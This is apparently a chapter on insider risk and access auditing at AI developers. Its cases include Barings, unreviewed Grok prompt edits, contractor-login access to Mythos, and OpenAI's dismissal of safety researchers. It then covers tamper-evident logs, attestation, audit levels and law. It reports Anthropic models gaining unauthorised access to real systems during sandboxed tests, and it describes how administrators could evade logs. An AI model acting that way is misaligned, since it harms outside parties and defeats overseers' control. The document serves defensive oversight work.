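Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures business in Singapore. He traded on the exchange and also managed the back office, whose staff confirm trades, make payments and check the bank's records against the exchange's. This arrangement would have violated a separation policy with k = 2, because Leeson held every permission in the task.

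The official inquiry into the collapse of Barings, published in July 1995 by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, describes how Nick Leeson hid his losses. From 1992 he put losing trades into an account numbered 88888 and had it left out of most reports to London. The hidden loss had reached about £208 million by the end of 1994, while his superiors believed he was one of their best earners. Two months later it was about £830 million, more than the bank's capital.

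Barings' internal audit team visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and reported that the general manager, Nick Leeson, could start a transaction and then have it settled and recorded as he wished. It recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques and approving the reconciliations. Management accepted this on paper, but Leeson was still doing the work when the bank collapsed. The auditors had also found the individual controls satisfactory and missed his secret account.

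Leeson could falsify the ledger, but he still needed real money to cover the losses. Barings' London office sent increasing amounts without matching the payments to clients' trades. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange began asking questions. The outside auditors also asked about a large sum that a client supposedly owed, and Leeson forged documents to support it. He fled on 23 February, and his colleagues soon found the losses. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1, and a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison. One of the inquiry's lessons was that directors must ensure managers quickly fix serious weaknesses found by internal audit.

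Leeson couldn't edit the record of payments from London. An AI developer has similar records in its network traffic and computing bills, provided that the people who can copy the weights don't also run the systems that produce those records. The comparison is limited, because a trading loss eventually has to be paid, whereas stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place and no money missing.

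### xAI: changing the instructions without review

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the disputed permission was the right to edit a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Changing a few words of a system prompt can change every answer the model gives, without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to reveal its instructions. One line told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

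A similar incident followed three months later. Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.

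By May at the latest, xAI had a review rule, but at least one person could still change Grok's live prompt without following it. Removing the bad line in February had fixed the prompt but left in place the permission that let someone add it. After the second incident, xAI promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and published Grok's prompts.

Publishing the prompt is an easy way to get more reviewers, though readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. An auditor who compares fingerprints of the weights would miss a change to the prompt, because the weights stay the same. The auditor also needs fingerprints of the prompt and any other text the software adds. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours, and xAI blamed an update to code that fed material to the bot, so guarding the prompt file alone would not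 have been enough to prevent it.

### Mythos Preview: a contractor's login

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access because the model was unusually good at cyberattacks. Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Apple and Goldman Sachs were among the partners that could use it. Some people who worked for Anthropic's contractors also had access to Anthropic's systems.

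Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its plan. Fortune (2026) describes the forum as a Discord chat. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tom's Hardware adds that they used ordinary online research tools and knowledge from an earlier data breach.

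The restriction therefore seems to have failed at a supplier, where a worker with legitimate access used it for an unapproved purpose. The public learned of it because a person familiar with the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", in a statement carried by Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The statement referred only to the report, though Anthropic may have noticed the group before the article appeared.

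The group said it had avoided questions about cybersecurity and had given the model simple jobs such as making websites. The account would have looked valid in an access log, but an account meant for evaluating a model has little reason to make websites. A monitor that compared each account's activity with its purpose might have raised an alarm, at least until the group learned to write prompts that looked like tests.

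Stricter logins would also help. METR requires users to prove their identity with a physical device, and it limits most of its services to devices approved in advance. A worker can't send such a device to friends in a chat room as he could a password, but he could still type their questions for them on an approved computer.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, treats the incident as one of several lapses. It reports that in March a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about Mythos early, and that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code program. The essay puts the leading companies' security at roughly RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. RAND's levels concern theft of the weights, and the group only queried the model, so the Mythos case doesn't disprove that estimate. But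 it shows that a director could learn little from an SL3 rating about who is using a dangerous model. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of every internal model, including versions without safeguards, and give the riskier ones stronger protection by default.

As of late April, Anthropic was still investigating and had not named the vendor, so outsiders could not tell whether it had closed one account or changed how all its contractors get access.

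### One test builder, several developers

A contractor can cause problems even if none of its staff misuse a login. When a developer pays an outside firm to build a hacking test, the developer usually controls the model and its safeguards, while the firm builds the simulated network the model works in. The developer often switches off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so the simulated network has to keep the model contained.

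In 2026 Meta and Google reportedly traced breaches of outside companies to tests they had run with the security firm Irregular. Anthropic has reported four similar incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that all four happened in tests built by "the same evaluation partner". The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

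Anthropic's account establishes that all four of its incidents involved the same supplier. "The same evaluation partner" could mean Irregular or another firm that builds such tests, so without confirmation it would be wrong to count Anthropic as a third developer affected by Irregular's tests.

If one contractor did build the faulty tests for several developers, then what looked like three or four separate safeguards was a single one, open to common-cause failure. Each developer could have made its own safeguard independent fairly easily. Its network staff could have checked before each test that the test environment had no route to the outside, and blocked outgoing traffic with equipment that the contractor didn't manage.

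A contractor's name might also recur simply because it runs many of the tests. If one firm runs 80 per cent of the industry's hacking tests and is as careful as its rivals, about 80 per cent of the accidents will happen in its tests. To tell whether a firm is careless, one would need to know how many tests it ran without trouble.

The contractor was only part of what went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so there was no misconfiguration, and a new contractor would not have prevented the incident.

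Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent carried out the search and missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer, before METR had read anything. They contained the fourth incident, from January.

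Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct isn't fully independent, though it is some reassurance that it found the known cases again. Anthropic also stopped its external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and arranged an independent review by METR.

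### OpenAI's three dismissals

The basic failure is clear in the cases above, but at OpenAI the two sides disagree about whether there was a breach. The information that might settle the question isn't public.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had unusual access to people or information. Korbak was the company's technical point of contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with board members, executives and people at other organisations on an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and an executive had once given her access to their email for recruiting.

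The disputed safeguard was OpenAI's rules on sensitive information. The fullest account of the inquiry is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

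The investigators suspected that secrets about model design had reached Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three researchers into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

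OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation in a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reprints. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. It also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI later described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

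The researchers replied to the company's safety committees in a letter dated a day before that statement. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to The Information and say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each of them also gives a separate account:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had written or when. He believes the real reason was his warnings about models becoming harder to monitor.
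- Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, kept his managers informed, and had authorisation to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it never did, and the two inboxes appeared as one. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

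Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke, or what the further breach of trust was. The Associated Press (2026) noted the lack of detail when it reported the company's defence. Employers often keep such details private for good legal reasons, and publishing the evidence might reveal the secrets OpenAI wanted to protect. The researchers can't fully prove their side either, because some of the messages no longer exist. Outsiders therefore have no sound basis for deciding between the two accounts.

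Many people have decided anyway, often based on OpenAI's record. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thought this history made it reasonable to suspect a pretext until OpenAI explained itself, but accepted that it might have good reasons for staying silent. The Aschenbrenner case is weak evidence about this one, especially since its facts are also disputed.

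Wang says she still had a permission granted for recruiting months after that purpose had ended, even though she had asked OpenAI to remove it. This counts against OpenAI's access controls whichever side is right about the rest of the story. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but under the principle of least privilege it should have. If OpenAI had removed the permission when Wang asked, there would have been no dispute over which emails she opened on purpose.

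### When rules against leaks keep auditors uninformed

A security team may not be able to tell an employee who reports a fault to an auditor from one who leaks a trade secret, because both send internal information to someone outside the company. Disappearing messages make the two even harder to tell apart. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice, since a deleted message can't be stolen from a lost phone. But deletion also destroys a record that could show what the sender disclosed and might clear an honest sender.

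Before the investigation of the Hugging Face attack began, people inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. According to the three researchers, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, so Korbak had to judge for himself how much METR could see.

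In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two others who help AI whistleblowers argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. Their criticism is fair only if the researchers stayed within their instructions, which OpenAI denies. But employees who don't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups.

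Even moderate fear could stop an embedded evaluator from hearing about a fault. Suppose five engineers know about the fault, and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling the evaluator. The evaluator then has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7⁵). If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 10 per cent, the figure falls to 41 per cent. These numbers are invented and probably too optimistic, because one frightening dismissal can silence all five engineers at once. Management would see no sign of the change, because there would be no record of engineers choosing not to speak.

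#### Approved channels

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has said it agrees with their recommendations, and it signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz points out that any company would say it supports such requests, and that employees will believe it only when they see people criticise the company and keep their jobs.

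Anthropic's simpler rule lets staff talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about a few listed subjects. This reverses the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, which is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. The rule suits an auditor the company has already screened, but it would be reckless for most outsiders.

Anthropic's list excludes model architecture, the subject at the centre of OpenAI's leak inquiry. So an Anthropic engineer who was worried about a less readable design could not simply explain it to METR. At least the engineer would know that beforehand and could look for another route. Larkmoor might write the routes down like this:

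| What an engineer wants to report | Route at Larkmoor |
|---|---|
| A monitor was off for a weekend | Straight to the outside evaluator, without approval |
| A new design makes the model's reasoning harder to read | The effect goes to the evaluator; the design goes to internal audit, which can inspect it |
| A fault that shows up in customers' conversations | The evaluator gets the number of the incident record, without customer data |
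| A manager has told staff not to mention a failed test | Evaluator, internal audit or the board committee, with the engineer's name withheld from management |

Larkmoor would also need a channel that is easier to use than Signal. It could keep the messages in a store that nobody can edit, let the security team see that a conversation took place, and require both the head of internal audit and a director to approve before anyone reads the contents. This would preserve evidence of a real leak without making honest engineers worry that a manager was reading their messages. The approvals would delay a leak inquiry by perhaps a day or two. In an emergency, security staff could suspend an engineer's access at once and read the messages later.

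METR proposed private interviews in October, according to a Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia. These would help people who don't want to write anything down, but the evaluator also needs permission to use what it hears. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish a private tip on the employee's word alone, so the tip is mainly useful for deciding where to look.

#### Protected reporting

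A company can still punish an employee for raising concerns through an approved channel and give a different reason for the punishment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, offers some protection. It bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks and who report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update their directors on the reports it receives.

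A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so someone who took a concern to the attorney general would have clearer protection than someone who took it to an on-site auditor. Auditors also need to hear about many problems that fall short of a substantial danger, such as a badly designed test, which an engineer could hardly report as a whistleblower's complaint.

A developer could fill part of the gap by promising in a contract not to punish good-faith disclosures to a named evaluator, and by letting the evaluator say publicly if it believes the company has broken that promise. It could also require multi-party authorisation for dismissals. At Larkmoor, for example, a board committee would read the evidence before the company fired anyone who serves as a contact for auditors, and the employee would receive written reasons and a chance to answer them. The company could suspend the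 employee's access during the review, on full pay, to prevent any further leaks.

Review by directors might not have changed the result at OpenAI, since they might have read the evidence and agreed with every dismissal. But the remaining staff would have known that someone outside management had checked the reasons, even if the company never published them. The drawback is that managers would find it harder to remove an underperforming employee who dealt with auditors, and a few people might seek the role for that protection.

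### How failures become public

All of these cases became public because something went wrong or people fell out, and often because an outsider noticed. They can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. They are probably not typical even of failures, since they exclude breaches that nobody reported.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report, commissioned an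 independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI lab has found the same problem. If the number is right, the public knows the details of only a small share of the incidents.

Anthropic's transcript searches are unusual because the company published how many transcripts it had searched, but the incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million, but that total includes huge numbers of transcripts in which Claude had little or no chance to attack anyone. The second rate therefore makes the risk look some 2,500 times smaller.

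Counting failures can make the better control look worse. Suppose one developer receives 1,000 improper access requests in a year and its two approvers stop 990, while another receives 50 and its single approver stops 45. The first developer has ten failures that journalists could find and the second has five, but the first lets through 1 per cent of improper requests and the second 10 per cent. A fair comparison requires the number of improper requests each developer stopped, which developers don't publish.

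## How access controls are themselves audited

A developer's internal auditors can count both the improper requests that its access controls blocked and those that got through. Larkmoor's internal audit team does this once a year for access to the model weights.

### Who can reach the weights

The audit starts with a list of every account that can run, change or copy the model's weights. An auditor watches the system produce the list, because an administrator working alone could leave off his own account. The list has to include accounts held by the cloud supplier's staff and accounts with access to backups, since a backup is as useful to a thief as the original.

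Suppose the list has 112 accounts. The auditor compares it with the staff list and finds that 96 accounts belong to current employees and 11 to automated programs, including AI agents. The other five belong to neither, so the security team suspends them the same day. The auditor also checks that each automated program is tied to a named employee.

The next check is whether the 96 employees still need their access. Under one control in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, organisations should review privileges regularly and remove those nobody can justify, though each organisation chooses how often. Managers will probably say everyone on their team needs access, so the auditor also looks at when each person last used it. Such a review should have caught the recruiting permission that Jasmine Wang says OpenAI left in place for months.

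The auditor then searches for forbidden combinations, such as one person who can both prepare and approve a copy. A program can run the k = 2 test on everyone's actual permissions in seconds, but only if it has the permissions from every system. The catalogue's text on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an engineer might hold the approval permission in the ticketing software and control the outgoing route in the network software, and neither system's own report would show the violation.

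Recorded permissions may differ from what the system enforces, so the auditor also tests whether the system blocks a forbidden action. The heads of audit and security agree to the test in writing, and the auditor puts a harmless dummy file in the same store as the weights, under the same rules. An engineer with only one approval then tries to copy it. The system should refuse, record the attempt and alert someone. If the copy succeeds, Larkmoor has found a serious fault without losing anything of value.

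The emergency route needs the same test. NIST accepts that an organisation may have to override its access controls, for example when lives are at risk, but it requires an audit record of each override. Larkmoor's auditor checks that every override has a record and reads all the records. Frequent overrides suggest that staff are using the emergency route to avoid waiting for a second approver.

For everyone who left or changed jobs during the year, the auditor compares the date of the change with the date their old access ended. Disabling a login sometimes doesn't end all access, because a session may stay open or a program may hold a key the person created.

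Suppliers' workers are harder to check because they don't appear on Larkmoor's staff list. A rule against outsiders holding privileged access may not help. NIST's version bars "non-organizational users" from such access, but contractors and guest researchers count as organisational users if they have a status equivalent to an employee's. The auditor therefore needs a current list of workers from each supplier, and should ask how quickly the supplier reports a departure. This check would not have caught the contractor's login in the Mythos case, which apparently belonged to someone who still had legitimate access.

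### How many approvals to read

A program can compare all 112 accounts with the staff list, but a person has to read an approval to judge whether it was justified. Larkmoor's auditors therefore take a random sample of sessions from the session log and look for the approval behind each one. Starting from the approvals would miss any session that had none.

Before looking, they define an exception, such as a session without a second approver. If a share p of all sessions are exceptions, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions contain none is

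(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5 per cent and n = 59, this is about 4.9 per cent. If the auditors find no exceptions in 59 sessions, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the exception rate is below 5 per cent. For any other limit, the sample has to satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

A limit of 1 per cent needs 299 clean sessions, and a limit of 0.1 per cent needs 2,995. These figures assume a very large number of sessions. If Larkmoor had only 200 in the year, 51 clean ones would be enough for the 5 per cent limit.

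One exception in 59 sessions supports an upper limit on the exception rate of only about 8 per cent. To support 5 per cent despite one exception, the auditors would need a sample of 93, chosen beforehand. If they read 59, find one exception and then read another 34 to try to lower the observed rate, the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 5 per cent exception rate rises from about 5 to 7.5 per cent. Larkmoor's training team had a similar advantage when it could keep submitting new versions to the safety test.

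The arithmetic also assumes that auditors recognise every exception they see. They might miss one where both signatures are present but neither approver read the request. If they miss a fifth of exceptions, 59 clean results support an upper limit of about 6.2 per cent on the exception rate.

Random samples can reveal widespread carelessness but, as with safety records, will probably miss a single rare event such as a theft. Auditors should also read every approval for a full copy of the weights, every emergency override and a selection of sessions at odd hours. They should report these results separately, because sessions chosen for looking suspicious are a poor guide to the overall rate.

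### Administrators and their own logs

An audit of access controls depends on the access log. An administrator who can edit the log could copy the model weights, delete the entry and pass the audit. The separation-of-duties control, AC-5, therefore prohibits staff who administer access from also administering the audit functions.

A related control, AU-9, protects the log itself. It separates permission to manage audit records from other administrative privileges, so that fewer people hold it. An optional addition, reproduced in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, requires two authorised people to approve moving or deleting selected records. It also suggests rotating the approval duty among staff to make collusion harder.

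Companies can follow the wording of such rules and still leave a gap. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9* gives an example from a US defence standard in which a junior administrator can't read, delete or change audit logs because senior administrators have full control of them. But if the senior administrators also manage access to the weights, they could erase the record of their own actions. Larkmoor would do better to give control of the log to someone outside the administrators' reporting line.

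### Logs that reveal tampering

The log's keeper might also be dishonest. In the earlier example, only Dev could alter the log, and he might be the thief or a friend of the thief. Cryptography can make a change to the log detectable, but it can't stop him from changing a file he controls.

The simplest method is a hash chain. Each log entry xᵢ gets a hash, the same kind of short code that auditors use to compare model files, but one that also depends on the previous entry's code:

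hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. If Dev alters the fifth entry, its code changes and so does every later one. He could recalculate the whole chain, but an auditor who had kept an earlier code would see that it no longer matched.

Checking a hash chain is slow because the auditor must check every entry between two saved codes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. In a log of eight entries, the system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four codes, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies the entry and three codes: the one for the fourth entry, the one for the first and second together, and the one for the fifth to eighth. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares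 it with the root the operator published.

Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof. A billion entries is just under 2³⁰, so a proof for one of them takes about 30 codes, or roughly one kilobyte if each code is 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events and produced proofs of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or about 150 million a day. Speed is therefore unlikely to justify keeping a log that administrators can edit without detection.

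A proof that one entry is in the log doesn't prove that no others are missing. If Dev removes the last hour of entries and builds a new tree from the rest, every remaining entry will have a valid proof under the new root. To catch him, the auditor needs a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log contains every entry covered by an earlier root. Dev can't produce this proof if he has deleted entries that the earlier root covered.

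How much Dev can rewrite without detection depends on how often someone else receives a root. If auditors collect it once a day, he can alter anything logged since the last collection. Crosby and Wallach prevent this by having the logger return a signed root after every event and the sender immediately pass that root to auditors. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Larkmoor could send its roots to the board committee and the outside evaluator without revealing anything about the entries.

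The same structure allows deletion under an agreed rule. For example, a company that had to erase customers' details after two years could use the log to prove that it removed only those entries.

### What a perfect log misses

Even a log that nobody can alter records only the actions that reach it. Crosby and Wallach note that insiders may want to act without being logged, as well as alter the history. An engineer could read the weights from a backup server that nobody connected to the log, or photograph a training method on a screen. An administrator could switch the logging off for an hour, and the log would still appear intact but have no entries for that hour.

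An intact log can also contain misleading entries. If a thief uses Priya's password, the entry names Priya, and if an approver signs a request without reading it, the log still records a genuine approval. NIST's catalogue includes a simple precaution against stolen passwords, which is to show people the time of their previous login when they log in. Priya may then notice a session on a day when she was on holiday.

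To look for missing entries, auditors can perform known actions and check that the log records each one. If the log misses 5 per cent of sessions at random, 59 test sessions have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one gap. But gaps are rarely random. A log might record every session through the approved interface and none through an old maintenance tool, so auditors have to test every route they can find.

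Auditors should compare the access log with records that whoever keeps the log doesn't control, such as network traffic and computing bills. If those records show a large transfer at three in the morning and the log has no matching session, the auditors should find out why, since either record could be wrong.

### Proof from the hardware

Auditors also need to know which model a test result belongs to. When they compared fingerprints of the released and tested weights, the weakness was that one engineer might supply both. Hardware attestation is a way to avoid this problem. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor signs a statement of exactly what software is in that area.

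*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer sends encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the auditor sends encrypted questions. The program inside runs the test and releases only a single combined result, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The signed statement ties that result to fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the scoring code, and goes into a public log. People who later use the model can check that it is the one that was tested.

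The researchers tested the design with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the design with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models.

| | Sealed area on an ordinary processor | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
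| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The seal roughly doubled the cost, from $2.61 to $5.80. Most of the rest of the increase came from using ordinary processors, which were about 22 times as expensive per token as the GPU. Together, these made the sealed test about 48 times as expensive as a normal one. A developer would hardly notice paying $580 instead of $12 for a test that needs ten million tokens, but the test would take 63 days instead of 14 hours. The GPU also ran an uncompressed version of the model, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy.

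Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with sealed areas could reduce the overhead to about five times. They note that this protection did not yet work across several GPUs, so it could not cover a frontier model too large for a single chip. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. Running the test on several makers' chips lets each reader choose which signature to believe, but then one compromised chip is enough to leak the weights.

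In an access audit, attestation can prove which weights were tested and what program ran on them, but it can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists. An engineer with access to the original file could still copy it from the developer's storage.

### Who audits the auditor

Internal auditors can also be careless, or under pressure from the people they check. A board can read their reports, but few directors could tell whether a sample of 59 sessions was random. An outside reviewer could repeat part of the work, as the independent colleges did in Gujarat. If the auditors wrongly passed three of the 59 sessions, a reviewer who rechecks 12 at random has about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. Rechecking all 59 would take little longer, because the first team has already collected the documents.

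Other audit firms could do the reviewing. They know the work well, but AI has so few evaluators that a firm that criticises a rival may soon be reviewed by that rival. Such reviews could help firms share methods but be less reliable for exposing misconduct.

A regulator can demand answers that a peer can't. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The new body would be a non-profit, would need government approval for its standards, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry.

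Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. These levels are separate from the access levels (AL1 to AL3) that Charnock and colleagues define for evaluators, although higher assurance requires deeper access.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
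|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal information; company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access; internal documents and logs; staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
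| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's systems; inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, given heavy investment.

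Larkmoor's access audit would differ at each level. At AAL-1, an outside auditor might receive an organisation chart and a signed statement that two people approve every copy of the weights. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample sessions and interview the approvers, which should reveal careless practice. At AAL-3, auditors could follow permission changes as they happen. At AAL-4, several teams that share no tools or suppliers would check that nobody had tampered with the logging system.

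METR's role at Anthropic has features of AAL-2, such as access to internal documents and conversations with staff. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires white-box access to every model and funding from someone other than the company being audited. An AAL-3 auditor would also need access to details of model architecture, which METR can't ask about.

### What financial audits cost and achieve

Public companies in the United States have a longer record of audits like these than AI companies do. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The work typically includes checking who can change the accounting systems and whether former employees have lost access.

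Companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could delay compliance with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

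Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied small companies that didn't need an outside auditor's opinion on their controls. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that the companies earned $719 million less because they failed to fix weak controls, and that $935 million in falls in market value came later than they should have. These last two figures shouldn't be added together, because the second measures a delay in bad news reaching shareholders rather than money lost. Companies with weak controls may also earn less for other reasons.

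The cost problem matters less for large AI developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. The benefits are harder to measure than those of auditing financial controls. Researchers can use later corrections to the accounts to measure failures of financial control, but a developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights.

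### What the law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes it as the first US law to require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. Most of its duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law or code | Status | What reaches internal access |
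|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework covering security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use; regular summaries of those risks to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Much the same as California, plus an annual outside audit that assesses internal controls |
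| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; signatories can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act | Protection against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out; descriptions of security measures and of how the company uses the model |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states use the same core template, which requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The duty therefore covers employees as well as hackers, but it doesn't limit how many people have access or require two approvals.

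Accounts of New York's audit rules differ. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists mandatory audits among the features Illinois added. Both agree that annual audits are new.

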